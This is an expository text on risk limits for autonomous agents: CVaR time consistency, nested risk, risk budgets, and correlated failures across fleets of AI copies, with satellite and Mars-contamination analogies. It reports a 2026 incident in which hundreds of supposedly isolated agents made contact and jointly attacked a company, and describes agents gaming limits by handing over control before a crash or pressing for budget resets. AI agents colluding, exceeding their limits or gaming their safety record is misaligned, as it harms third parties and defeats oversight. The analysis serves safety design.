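Suppose every way of continuing in the rain carries a risk of at least 3 per cent, and the designer is unwilling to let the robot continue. Stopping is the obvious choice if there is somewhere safe to do it. If parking under an awning carries a risk of 0.1 per cent, the total risk falls to 0.46 per cent.

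Stopping is harder to defend when a yearly budget has run out. A robot that uses up its tolerance in June would be idle until January, and its owner would press for an exception. A robot with tolerance left over in December would lose it at the end of the year, so it has a reason to take the high street for trivial gains. Spreading the tolerance evenly over the year would reduce both problems, but would also stop the robot from using more when a delivery is urgent.

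The robot could also hand over to a remote operator. If she has a 3 per cent chance of a collision in the rain, the total risk is 0.75 per cent, which is within the limit. If taking over at short notice flusters her and her risk is 8 per cent, the total is 1.25 per cent, which is over the limit. In both cases, the robot's record includes only the 0.45 per cent from dry trips. A limit that counts only collisions under the robot's control therefore rewards it for handing over just before a crash. To remove that incentive, the designer has to count what happens after the handover towards the robot's limit too.

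The third option is to reset the budget, but repeated resets can raise the total risk above the tolerance. If the owner resets a 1 per cent annual budget every month, the risk over the year can reach 11.4 per cent. Each reset can sound reasonable, because the risks the robot has already survived are over and taking the high street yesterday doesn't make the road more dangerous today. But the tolerance covers all the runs that could have followed from the plan, including those that ended in a collision, and the owner only considers a reset in the runs that didn't.

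Resetting the budget on a fixed date is harmless as long as everyone understands that the tolerance then applies to each period separately. Resetting it whenever it runs out removes the limit, and an agent that can influence the decision has a reason to argue for a reset. Emergencies are a better argument for flexibility. In Tarsney's example, a rescuer has to let ten people die because of risks she took years ago, which is a good reason to hold back part of the budget for emergencies. The designer should define these in advance, because almost any delivery can be described as urgent.

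### Keeping an account of the cost

Some violations build up gradually, such as overloading a power line too much over a season. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, limit the probability that the total harm in a run exceeds a threshold d. The current state of the grid doesn't show how close the run is to that threshold, so they add to the state a remaining budget b, the amount of harm still allowed. This budget is separate from the tolerance δ, which is a probability.

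Let q(s, b, t) be the probability that the budget runs out if the agent is in state s at step t with b left. For a fixed policy that takes action a in that situation,

q(s, b, t) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × q(s′, b − cost, t + 1), summed over the possible next states s′.

At the final step, q is 1 if the budget is below zero and 0 otherwise. A computer can start there and work backwards to the first step. This is a Bellman recursion, the standard way to calculate long-run values in a Markov decision process.

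For example, suppose the robot commits a violation if it scrapes parked cars twice in three steps. It has a 10 per cent chance of a scrape at each fast step and a 2 per cent chance at each slow one. Its policy is to drive fast until the first scrape and slowly afterwards.

| Steps left | No scrape so far | One scrape so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0% = 0.2% | 1 − 0.98² = 3.96% |
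| 3 | 0.1 × 3.96% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.58% | (cannot happen) |

The policy meets a 1 per cent tolerance, but driving fast throughout does not, because it has a 2.8 per cent chance of a violation. An agent has to take its past scrapes into account to follow the better policy.

The recursion needs the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which a learning agent doesn't know. Lu and Yi's algorithm samples each combination of state and action many times and works out from the samples which probabilities are plausible. At every stage of the recursion, it uses the plausible probabilities that make a violation most likely. It also rounds costs up and the initial budget down. The result is the certificate, an upper bound on the probability of a violation. With high confidence, the bound holds for every policy at once, so the algorithm can use the same samples for all of them. If no policy has a low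 enough bound, the algorithm reports that the problem is unresolved.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of samples that guarantees a good result is

|S| × |A| × [ 1/((1 − γ)³g²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ].

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and γ is the discount factor, by which the weight of a cost or reward shrinks with each step. The first term is the price of finding a policy whose return is within g of the best. The second is the price of checking the limit, where ρ is how far inside the limit that best policy has to be. Lu and Yi also prove that, in the worst case, no method can do substantially better.

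The second term grows quickly as the tolerance δ shrinks. No policy has a violation probability below zero, so ρ can't be larger than δ. At a tolerance of one in a million, the guarantee requires roughly a trillion samples or more for each combination of state and action. This may be far more than necessary, because the worst case is taken over all tolerances and may not occur at a tiny δ.

The bound also doesn't count the computation needed to find the policy. Lu and Yi assume a planning oracle, a solver that always finds a nearly optimal policy among those with a low enough certificate, and they don't claim that a fast one exists. With only ten states, three actions and ten steps, there are 3¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, and there are more when the policy can also depend on the remaining budget. The guarantee also assumes that each action can lead to only a few different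 states. A second algorithm needs no oracle. It improves a policy gradually and then tests it on fresh runs, but it may settle on a policy that is far from the best or that fails the test.

They tested the first algorithm on a simulated power grid with a battery, allowing at most a 15 per cent chance that the total overload would exceed the threshold. With 5,000 samples for each combination of state and action, it found the best permitted policy in all 60 trials. A rival method capped the average overload at a level low enough to guarantee the same 15 per cent limit by Markov's inequality. Even with perfect knowledge of the grid, the best return under that cap was 0.2 per cent lower. The experiment confirms that the recursion works on a problem small enough to solve, but the gain was slight and a 15 per cent tolerance is much looser than a ban.

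### How discounting hides late violations

Lu and Yi's limit applies to the discounted total

c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …,

where c_t is the cost at step t, between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the total finite over an endless run. It also makes a late violation count for almost nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 1 at step 1,000 adds only 0.00004 to the total.

With a threshold of 0.3, as in the power-grid test, a single cost of 1 breaks the limit at any step up to 119, but not from step 120 onwards if there were no earlier costs. From step 580, an agent with no earlier costs could incur the maximum cost at every step forever and still comply, because the discounted costs would total less than 0.3. If each step is one of the robot's trips, it reaches step 580 after three weeks. The certificate also excludes all costs after a cut-off step, beyond which the remaining discounted cost is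 too small to matter.

Discounting can make sense for rewards, or if the run really has a 1 per cent chance of ending at each step. But it makes no sense for a ban on hitting people, because someone the robot hits on its thousandth trip is hurt just as badly as someone it hits on its first. If the run has a fixed length, such as a year of trips, the recursion doesn't need discounting, and the designer can count every violation in full, whenever it happens.

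## Why can a tail-average limit change its verdict midway?

CVaR is the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases, say the worst 10 per cent, so its value depends on which cases are still possible. Halfway through a trip, some of the cases that were possible at the start have been ruled out, and the worst 10 per cent of the remainder is a different group. A plan can therefore meet a CVaR limit at the start and break it halfway through, even though nothing unforeseen has happened.

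### Going on in the rain

Suppose the delivery robot has a CVaR cap of 2, with a tail fraction of 10 per cent. On nine trips out of ten the weather stays dry and the robot has no loss. On the tenth it rains, and the robot can either go on, with a 10 per cent chance of a collision that causes a loss of 10, or shelter until the food it is carrying spoils, which causes a certain loss of 2.

| Plan for rain | CVaR at the start | CVaR once it rains |
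|---|---|---|
| Go on | 0.01 × 10 / 0.1 = 1 | 0.1 × 10 / 0.1 = 10 |
| Shelter | 0.1 × 2 / 0.1 = 2 | 2 |

At the start, both plans are within the cap and going on has the lower CVaR, so a robot that minimizes CVaR sets out planning to go on. Once the rain comes, the CVaR of going on is five times the cap, so the robot has to shelter.

At the start, the worst 10 per cent of trips are the rainy ones. The robot averages over all of them, which gives a loss of 1 for going on and 2 for sheltering. Once it is raining, the worst 10 per cent of the remaining cases are only one in a hundred of all trips, and they all end in a collision.

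The opposite can also happen. Suppose a draw at the depot sends the robot either to the market, where it always knocks over some crates (a loss of 2), or to the park, where it has a 2 per cent chance of a collision that costs 10. CVaR is 2 in both places, so the robot may work in either. Before the draw, however, the worst 10 per cent of trips consists of 1 per cent with a collision in the park and 9 per cent at the market, so CVaR is

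(0.01 × 10 + 0.09 × 2) / 0.1 = 2.8.

This exceeds the cap, so the owner has to cancel the draw even though either result would have been acceptable. A CVaR cap can likewise forbid a coin toss between two permitted options.

Majumdar and Pavone give a similar example with a tail fraction of two thirds. They regard such reversals as irrational and want risk measures to be time consistent. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) states this condition for a single step. If two plans cost the same now, and the first is no riskier than the second whichever state comes next, then the first must be no riskier now. CVaR over the whole run breaks this rule because sheltering is riskier than going on at the start, even though it is no riskier in either kind of weather.

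Time consistency concerns how plans are ranked, so a plan can still break a fixed cap midway even when the measure is time consistent. The ordinary average is time consistent, but the average loss from going on is 0.1 at the start and 1 once it rains, so rain would also break a cap of 0.5 on the average. The worst possible loss can never rise as the robot learns more, so a plan that meets a cap on it at the start will keep meeting it.

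### Applying CVaR again at each step

One repair is to nest the assessments. Majumdar and Pavone recommend this method and credit it to Andrzej Ruszczyński's work of 2010. If Z₀, Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the losses at successive steps, the nested risk is

Z₀ + ρ₀(Z₁ + ρ₁(Z₂ + …)),

where each ρ is a one-step measure, such as CVaR, that the robot applies with what it knows at that step. The robot works backwards from the end. Going on scores 10 in the rain and 0 in dry weather, and a 10 per cent chance of a score of 10 has a CVaR of 10, so the plan to go on already fails at the start. Sheltering scores 2 at both points, so the robot plans to shelter and then does so. The draw at the depot also passes, because it scores 2 whatever the result.

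Nesting can be very cautious. Suppose that each step carries an independent 10 per cent chance of losing 1, and the tail fraction is again 10 per cent. Over two steps, the robot loses 2 in 1 per cent of runs and 1 in 18 per cent, so CVaR over the whole run is

(0.01 × 2 + 0.09 × 1) / 0.1 = 1.1.

The nested risk is 2, because the worst 10 per cent of cases at each step all lose 1, and the two losses are added as if both were certain. Over ten steps, the whole-run figure is about 2.85 and the nested figure is 10, which is the worst possible result and has a probability of one in ten billion.

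The gap arises because CVaR is also the highest average loss an opponent can cause by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α. With α = 0.1, applying CVaR once to the whole run lets the opponent multiply probabilities by at most 10. Nesting allows a factor of 10 at every step, which compounds to as much as ten billion over ten steps.

Nesting is less extreme when losses are rarer than the tail fraction. With a 1 per cent chance of losing 1 at each of 100 steps, the nested risk is 10, while the tail average for the whole run is about 3 and the worst-case loss is 100.

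### When nesting becomes a ban

For a prohibition, let the loss be 1 if any violation occurs during the run and 0 otherwise. If every step has an independent probability ε of a violation, and ε is at most α, the nested risk over T steps is

1 − (1 − ε/α)^T.

This is the usual formula for the chance of at least one violation, with each step's risk multiplied by 1/α. For 10,000 trips, each with a one-in-a-million risk, and a tail fraction of 10 per cent, it gives 0.095. CVaR over the whole run is almost the same, at 0.0995. Nesting therefore makes little difference to the measured risk of accidents that are rare and happen without warning.

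Nested CVaR can be far higher than CVaR over the whole run when danger develops in stages. Suppose a collision scores 1 and happens only if six things go wrong in turn, each with a chance of one in ten once the earlier ones have happened, and the robot observes each as it occurs. The total probability is one in a million, so CVaR over the worst 10 per cent of runs is 0.00001. Nested CVaR is calculated backwards from the last stage, where a 10 per cent chance of a collision gives a CVaR of 1. The stage before has a 10 per cent chance of reaching that score of 1, so its CVaR is also 1, and the same holds back to the start. The nested risk therefore equals that of a certain collision, and any nested cap below 1 forbids the trip. Many ordinary trips could go wrong in some such sequence, so the limit comes close to a total ban.

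The score also depends on how often the robot reassesses its risk. A robot that learned only whether the trip had ended in a collision would score 0.00001 for the same trip. A nested limit therefore creates the wrong incentive, because a designer could make it easier to meet by having the robot reassess its risk less often.

Even a free test can make the nested score worse. Suppose the robot's brakes have a 2 per cent chance of failing, with a loss of 10, so that its CVaR over the worst 10 per cent of outcomes is 2. A test catches every fault but also gives false alarms. It raises an alarm 10 per cent of the time, and after an alarm the chance of failure is 20 per cent. Continuing would then score 10 and returning to the depot would score 5, so the robot would return. A 10 per cent chance of a score of 5 makes the nested score 5, compared with 2 without the test.

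*Depth or Description?* (2026) found a similar effect in a planner that can ask questions before it acts. When the planner gave tail risk only a little weight, nesting made it ask fewer questions and take the bold action unprotected, which could worsen its worst results. At the stricter tail setting, nesting gave modest protection but lowered ordinary performance by about as much. The average score in the worst cases rose by 0.024 when the planner looked one step ahead and by 0.040 when it looked two steps ahead, while the overall average fell by 0.027 and 0.037. The 0.024 gain is barely distinguishable from zero.

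A nested cap does not guarantee the whole-run cap either. The draw at the depot has a nested risk of 2 but a whole-run CVaR of 2.8. A nested score of 2 also does not describe the average loss in any identifiable share of trips. Majumdar and Pavone acknowledge that nested measures are harder to interpret, and *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) makes the same point. This matters because a regulator has to explain to the public what the robot's certificate means.

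No choice of one-step measure removes the conflict. Citing earlier proofs, Shapiro and Li (2026) report in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* that, among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of losses, only the average and the worst case can be broken down exactly into one-step measures of the same kind. A designer who insists on an exact match must therefore limit either the average, which gives the tail no extra weight, or the worst case, which amounts to a ban.

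### Keeping a record of losses

The other repair keeps the original whole-run limit and gives the agent a running total of its losses. Once the cut-off t in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula is fixed, the agent only has to minimise the average overshoot, and standard step-by-step methods can do that if the agent knows this total. Bäuerle and Ott (2011) therefore added it to the state, and Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues used the same idea in their learning algorithms. The designer solves the problem for many values of t and keeps the best solution.

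In the rain example, the best cut-off is 0. When it rains, the average overshoot is 1 if the robot goes on and 2 if it shelters, so the robot goes on as planned. It sticks to its plan because it does not recalculate the worst 10 per cent after the rain starts.

Tracking the running total makes the problem much larger, because the total can take any value and has no natural upper limit. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) calls this method "stock augmentation" and shows that an algorithm that tracks the whole distribution of results, combined with a search over a grid of starting values, can get within a set margin of the best CVaR.

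An agent with such a record can also become indifferent to further losses. In the ten-step example the cut-off is 2. If the agent has lost nothing after eight steps, it cannot exceed the cut-off, so it gains nothing by avoiding a loss at either of the last two steps. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) points out that an agent which cares only about CVaR becomes indifferent between such plans, and that it learns more slowly because the tied actions give it no signal. The paper's remedy is to give the average result a small weight too. This is essential for a ban, because otherwise an agent with a good record could cause small harms without penalty.

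Once an agent's losses have passed the cut-off, it weighs any further loss by its expected size. It treats a 10 per cent chance of losing 10 as no worse than a certain loss of 1, so it no longer takes special care to avoid a disaster.

### A shortcut that flatters the plan

An agent can keep track of its tail fraction instead of recording its losses. In the rain example, the worst 10 per cent of trips, as judged at the start, are the rainy ones. To stay consistent with that assessment, the robot should average over 100 per cent of cases once it rains and ignore the dry trips. In the draw, the corresponding fractions are 2 per cent in the park and 18 per cent at the market. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) cites Godin's proof that, under some technical conditions, whole-run CVaR is time consistent if the tail fraction may vary in this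 way.

A tail fraction lies between 0 and 1, so it is much easier to store than a running total. Chow, Tamar and colleagues built a planning method on the tail fraction in 2015, and many later papers adopted it. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the method can miss the best policy, however finely the computer divides the range of fractions.

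Their example uses gains instead of losses. An agent wants the highest average gain in the worst half of cases. With equal probability it starts in a state where it gains 10, or in one where it must choose between 0 for certain and a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and otherwise gains 100. If it plans to take the certain 0, its worst half averages 0. If it plans to gamble, the average is

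(0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14.

The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the method promises 4.

The error comes from the order of moves. CVaR can again be treated as an opponent who decides how much of the worst half comes from each state. In reality, the agent commits to a policy and the opponent responds, but the method lets the agent respond to the opponent. If the opponent puts the whole tail in the state with the choice, the agent gambles, for an average gain of 40. The opponent does best to put only 60 per cent of the tail there, which gives the agent 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, a value that no actual policy achieves.

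In another example, the method estimates a value of 100 but picks an action whose true value is 0, although an action worth 50 was available. Hau and colleagues show that the shortfall can be arbitrarily large. They also find that the decomposition remains correct for evaluating a fixed policy and that methods that record the running total are unaffected. A similar decomposition works for VaR, so a planner with a chance constraint can avoid this particular error.

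Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the fault to inconsistent tracking of the tail fraction. In the example with the promise of 100, the policy is cautious when its tail fraction is at most a half and bold when it is higher. The method keeps the fraction at a half, so the agent takes the cautious action. But the worst half of the runs are then exactly those that pass through this state, so the fraction there should have been 1, and the policy would have been bold. They also prove that the promised value is never worse than the true one. Any error therefore makes a plan look better than it is, so the plan can appear to meet a safety limit that it breaks.

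They also show that one policy can't always be the best for every level of caution, though their proof covers only policies that don't randomise. In their example, the best policies for starting fractions of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with a current fraction of 0.5, but each takes a different action there. They advise training a separate policy for each chosen level. A designer who uses the shortcut anyway should simulate the finished policy over whole runs and calculate its CVaR directly.

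### Which agent keeps to its plan?

An agent with a whole-run limit and a record of its losses will do what its owner approved unless someone reapplies the limit partway through. If an engineer restarts the planner in the rain with a new 10 per cent tail, the robot shelters instead of driving on as planned. The robot's reliability depends on protecting the record and the cut-off. Keeping to the plan also means driving on with a 10 per cent chance of a collision.

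An agent with a nested limit needs no such protection. It can replan at any moment, without remembering its earlier losses, and reach the same decision. It is easier to trust, but it may refuse nearly every trip on which danger could build up in stages.

Calling a policy "time consistent" is informative only if the designer fixed the later risk measures before choosing the policy. Shapiro and Li show that, for almost any policy, one can construct later risk measures under which it is time consistent, as long as no other policy is uniformly better. They build these measures from the tail events in which the policy does at least as well as its rivals.

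A designer can also combine the whole-run cap with a second, looser cap for each situation the robot may face. Suppose the whole-run cap is 2 and the cap in any weather is 5. From the start, the robot has to plan to shelter, and it then has no reason to change its plan when it rains. However, a robot that never checked the weather could still escape the second cap.

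## What happens when many copies run under the same limit?

Suppose a company runs a million copies of one AI agent, and each copy has a one in a million chance of a violation on any given day. The expected number of violations a day is

1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1.

Averages add up whether or not the copies fail independently, so the expected number of violations is 1 in both cases. Connections between the failures change how the violations cluster.

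If the copies fail independently, the chance of at least one violation is 63 per cent, by the same formula as for a long run of trips. The worst 1 per cent of days consists of 0.37 per cent with five or more violations and 0.63 per cent with four, and the average over them is about 4.4. Now suppose that the copies all fail together or not at all. The chance of any violation is one in a million, but a million violations then follow. The worst 1 per cent of cases includes that disaster and a great many harmless days, so its average is

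0.000001 × 1,000,000 / 0.01 = 100.

Which fleet is safer depends on the measure. The fleet that fails together is much safer under a chance constraint on any violation and under VaR at 1 per cent, which is 0 for that fleet and 4 for the independent one. The independent fleet is safer under CVaR.

Someone who thinks a single violation is a catastrophe should want the copies to fail together, because catastrophes then happen on the fewest days. Independent failures are preferable if harm grows faster than the number of violations. With the exponent of 1.2 that the American reactor committee applied to large accidents, the expected harm per day is about 1.1 for the independent fleet and 15.8 for the fleet whose copies fail together. Independent failures also let the company correct a fault after one violation, whereas simultaneous failures produce a million violations before it can respond.

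### Why copies tend to fail together

Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, so they have the same faults. Sharing a fault doesn't by itself make them fail on the same day. Suppose the delivery robots can't recognise a person in a silver raincoat at dusk. The robots meet such people at different times, so given that they all have this fault, their collisions are more or less independent.

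But nobody knows beforehand whether the fault exists, and the answer is the same for every copy. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that tonight's update contains a fault which gives each copy a one in 10,000 chance of a violation tomorrow. Without the fault, no copy will fail. Each copy's risk is still

0.01 × 0.0001 = one in a million,

but if the fault exists, the company should expect 100 violations. The average in the worst 1 per cent of cases is therefore 100, as high as if the whole fleet failed together.

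Triggers can also reach many copies at once. The first snow of winter falls on every robot in a region, and a message that misleads one copy of a language model may reach thousands of others within an hour. Copies that choose their words partly at random won't all respond identically, but a message that misleads a copy nine times out of ten would still mislead about 900,000 of a million copies that received it.

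Contact between copies is a third cause, and it can change the risk of each copy as well as the correlation. Suppose each copy that commits a violation draws in 0.9 others on average. One spontaneous violation then leads to

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10

violations in total. A copy that had a one in a million risk when engineers tested it alone has a risk of one in 100,000 in the fleet, so it breaks the limit it appeared to meet.

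In July 2026, such a group grew to hundreds of agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, running several different models, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 made contact with each other, and about 700 of these joined one attack on the company Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation METR.

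If each agent had a 1 per cent chance of joining, independently of the others, we would expect 12 of the 1,200 to take part, and even 50 would be extremely unlikely. It is therefore implausible that the 700 went wrong separately by bad luck. The counts can't separate the effect of contact from that of similar tasks and similar models, and one incident can't show how often such things happen.

### Between the two extremes

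A real fleet will usually lie somewhere between independence and total failure. The mathematician Oldřich Vasicek developed a simple model of such cases for banks, whose borrowers are more likely to default together in a recession. Applied to the fleet, it gives each copy i a score for the day:

X_i = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × E_i.

M stands for conditions that the whole fleet shares, and E_i for conditions that only copy i meets. M and the E_i are independent normal variables with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each copy's score has the same distribution, and the scores of any two copies have correlation ρ. A copy commits a violation if its score falls below −4.75, which has a probability of one in a million.

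Once M takes some value m, the remaining differences between copies are independent. Each copy's chance of a violation is then

Φ( (−4.75 − √ρ × m) / √(1 − ρ) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable of this kind falls below x.

Let ρ be 0.5. On an average day, when M is 0, each copy's chance of a violation is about nine in a trillion, and the chance of any violation across the fleet is about one in 100,000. On one day in a thousand, M falls below −3.09. When M is −3.09, each copy's chance is Φ(−3.63), or about 0.00014, so the expected number of violations across the fleet is about 140. The figures below for ρ = 0.5 average over all values of M, and the other rows are calculated the same way.

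| Correlation ρ | Chance of at least one violation in a day | Average number in the worst 1 per cent of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 per cent | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 35 per cent | 22 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 per cent | 95 |
| 1 | 0.0001 per cent | 100 |

A correlation of only 0.1 makes the tail average five times as high but makes days with any violation much rarer. An owner who counts only the days without violations would conclude that the fleet had become safer.

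The model's weak point is ρ, because violations this rare leave almost no data in the fleet's own record for estimating it. The model also assumes M is normally distributed for convenience, but shared conditions could have a much heavier tail.

### Would different models be safer?

A company could try to reduce the correlation by running several different models, but research suggests that this helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for guessing.

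On both leaderboards, models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong. On the second, where the data included architecture, models with the same architecture did too. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Buyers who pick the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than they expect. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

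That measure ignores how often two models go wrong on the same question. Suppose each of two models gets 10 questions wrong out of 100, both are wrong on 5, and they give the same wrong answer on 3 of those. They agree on 60 per cent of their shared errors. But there are 15 questions that at least one model gets wrong, and they make the same mistake on only 3 of these, or 20 per cent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the second kind of measure, calculated from repeated answers to each question. This kind is closer to what the owner of a fleet needs to know.

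Polling several models doesn't necessarily remove shared mistakes either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

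*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The typical range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research. Part of the 0.77 may also reflect the questions rather than the models, because some questions end in a surprise that pushes every sensible forecaster's error in the same direction.

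Kim and colleagues also simulated what happens when employers rely on such models. Up to 20 firms ranked the same applicants for the same job, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interview would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. Some of them were presumably unsuited to the job, so the firms weren't always wrong to agree. Even so, applying to the other 19 firms gave rejected applicants much less of a second chance than the number of firms suggests.

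All this evidence concerns ordinary mistakes, which are common. The correlation could be quite different for forbidden acts, which are rare and which developers specifically train against. Still, a designer who assumes that two models fail independently needs evidence for that, and these results suggest the opposite.

### What a limit on each copy guarantees

If each of N copies has at most a probability δ of a violation, the expected number of violations and, by the union bound, the chance of any violation are both at most Nδ. For a million copies limited to one in a million each, that bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. To keep the chance of any violation in the fleet to 1 per cent a day, however the copies' failures are correlated, each copy would need a daily limit of one in 100 million. That limit is about right if the copies fail independently, but a million times stricter than necessary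 if they always fail together.

The limit on the expected number also constrains large disasters. Markov's inequality gives

P(at least k violations) ≤ Nδ/k,

so the chance of 1,000 or more violations in a day is at most one in a thousand in this fleet. The worst arrangement for a disaster of that size is one in which the copies fail in batches. If the fleet consists of 1,000 batches of 1,000 copies, and each batch fails as a whole with a probability of one in a million, the chance that some batch fails is almost exactly one in a thousand. Batches of this kind could arise if a company gives each city its own version of the software.

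CVaR gives a useful bound because it is subadditive, so the fleet's CVaR is at most the sum of the copies' CVaRs. At a tail fraction of 1 per cent, each copy has a CVaR of

0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001,

and a million of these add up to 100. The fleet that fails together reaches exactly that figure. A designer who wants to keep the fleet's CVaR to 10 can therefore cap each copy at 0.00001 without knowing anything about the correlation.

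Limits on VaR do not provide this protection. At the 1 per cent level, each copy has a VaR of 0, so the individual VaRs sum to 0, but the fleet of independent copies has a VaR of 4.

These bounds assume that each copy meets its limit in the conditions in which it runs, including any contact with other copies. They also weaken as the fleet grows, because an owner who doubles the number of copies doubles the total tolerance without breaking a rule, much as an owner under a limit per trip can gain tolerance by splitting trips. A major advantage of a limit on each copy is that a copy can comply without knowing how many others exist or what they are doing.

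### Planetary missions and a shared budget

The alternative is to set the total risk first. In 1965, the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman considered how clean spacecraft had to be to avoid contaminating Mars with microbes from Earth before biologists could study it. They started with an acceptable chance of contamination for the whole programme of exploration, about one in a thousand, and used the expected number of missions to work out a standard for each spacecraft. If 100 missions shared that risk equally, each could have a one in 100,000 chance of contaminating the planet.

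The Committee on Space Research, an international scientific body, adopted limits based on this approach in the 1960s and shared the total among the spacefaring nations. Because the total is fixed, a country that wants to fly more missions has to make each one cleaner so that the overall risk doesn't rise. A shared total suits contamination particularly well because once Earth microbes are spreading on Mars, a second contaminated lander does comparatively little further damage.

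But dividing a budget in advance requires a forecast of how many will share it. The planners of the 1960s expected far more landings than there were. With AI systems the forecast could easily be too low, since copying software is much quicker than building a spacecraft. If an owner divides a daily tolerance of 1 per cent among a million copies and then starts another million under the same individual limit, the total doubles. The budget holds only if somebody controls the number of copies or reduces each copy's share as the number grows.

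### Satellites

Satellite regulators have faced the same choice. As of September 2023, the American communications regulator, the FCC, required each satellite that falls back to Earth to have less than a one in 10,000 chance of injuring or killing somebody, but it set no limit for a whole constellation (a fleet of similar satellites under one operator).

The Federal Aviation Administration's *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023) estimates the total risk from re-entering satellites and rocket parts. The expected toll on the ground was 0.072 casualties in 2021 and could reach about 0.6 a year by 2035, or roughly one person every two years. Shared equally among eight billion people, the 2035 figure is an annual risk of about one in 13 billion each. Re-entries would therefore easily meet a limit on each person's risk but might exceed a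 limit on the chance that anybody gets hurt. The FAA considers individual risk the better way to assess such rare accidents.

More than 85 per cent of the predicted risk in 2035 comes from launches of SpaceX's Starlink satellites. SpaceX says that these burn up completely as they fall, and the FAA expects the risk to rise only minimally if that is right. The journalist Frank Landymore reported that SpaceX called the analysis "deeply flawed". Whoever is right, thousands of the satellites share a design that determines whether they are harmless, even though they come down one at a time and any injuries they cause would be separate accidents.

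Whether to set a limit for the whole fleet has been an open question for years. Ailor (2020) noted that nobody had discussed a yearly limit for re-entries from large constellations, although test ranges had limits that could serve as a guide. In its debris order (Federal Register, 2020), the FCC asked for comments on casualty risk and on the collision risk of systems with many satellites. American government guidelines from 2019 had already advised operators of large constellations to limit their cumulative casualty risk. The comments that followed split as the commenters' interests would predict. Operators that had or might have large constellations generally preferred to assess each satellite separately, while everyone else preferred to assess the total.

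According to the FAA, an annual budget for all operators would raise practical difficulties:

- If operators draw on the budget in order of application, early applicants could use it up.
- If they share it equally, everyone has to apply at the start of the year.
- A satellite's risk could count in the year of its launch or in the year of its re-entry, which is hard to predict.

A company with a million copies of its own agent avoids most of these problems because it can keep one account for all the copies. The problems return when several companies share the budget. A regulator may also lack authority over part of the fleet. The FAA, for instance, can't regulate satellites that foreign companies launch from other countries.

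Debris from one collision in orbit can also cause others. NASA nevertheless advised the FCC in 2019 to apply its limit of a one-in-a-thousand lifetime risk of hitting a large object to each satellite, not to a constellation as a whole. The industry group CSF (2024) quoted this advice in a filing and argued that case-by-case assessment and constant changes to licences would hold back even well-meaning operators. This is a real drawback of assessing whole fleets, but 10,000 satellites that each use the full allowance would have ten collisions with large objects on average, before counting any that the debris causes.

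The FCC returned to the subject in 2024, when it asked how to assess satellites that lose the ability to manoeuvre when they are part of a larger constellation, and what to require of an operator whose constellation exceeds a standard level of collision risk (Inside Global Tech, *FCC's Space Bureau Seeks Further Input on Regulation of Orbital Debris*, 2024). In July 2026, the FCC's chairman presented new licensing rules meant to let companies operate "at the scale of hundreds of thousands of satellites".

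A limit on each satellite allows more total harm when there are many satellites. Scientific American reports that SpaceX has applied to launch up to a million satellites as an orbital data centre, compared with about 14,000 active satellites today. According to *SpaceX's orbital data centers would create a new category of e-waste*, about 200,000 would retire each year, and about 40,000 of those would definitely fall back into the atmosphere. If each of the 40,000 carried the maximum permitted casualty risk of one in 10,000, they would injure or kill four people a year on average, even though every satellite complied with the limit. If they all burned up completely, as SpaceX says Starlink satellites do, they would injure or kill no one.

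### Limiting simultaneous failures

Neither a limit on each copy nor a shared budget for the expected number of violations distinguishes one violation a day from a million violations on one day in a million. A separate limit can do so:

P(more than k copies commit a violation on the same day) ≤ δ.

With k at 1,000 and δ at one in 10 million, a fleet whose copies fail independently meets the limit easily, while a fleet whose copies fail together exceeds it by a factor of ten. No copy can meet this requirement by itself, because whether the fleet meets it depends on what the copies have in common. Somebody has to control the updates, the contact between copies and the inputs they all receive.

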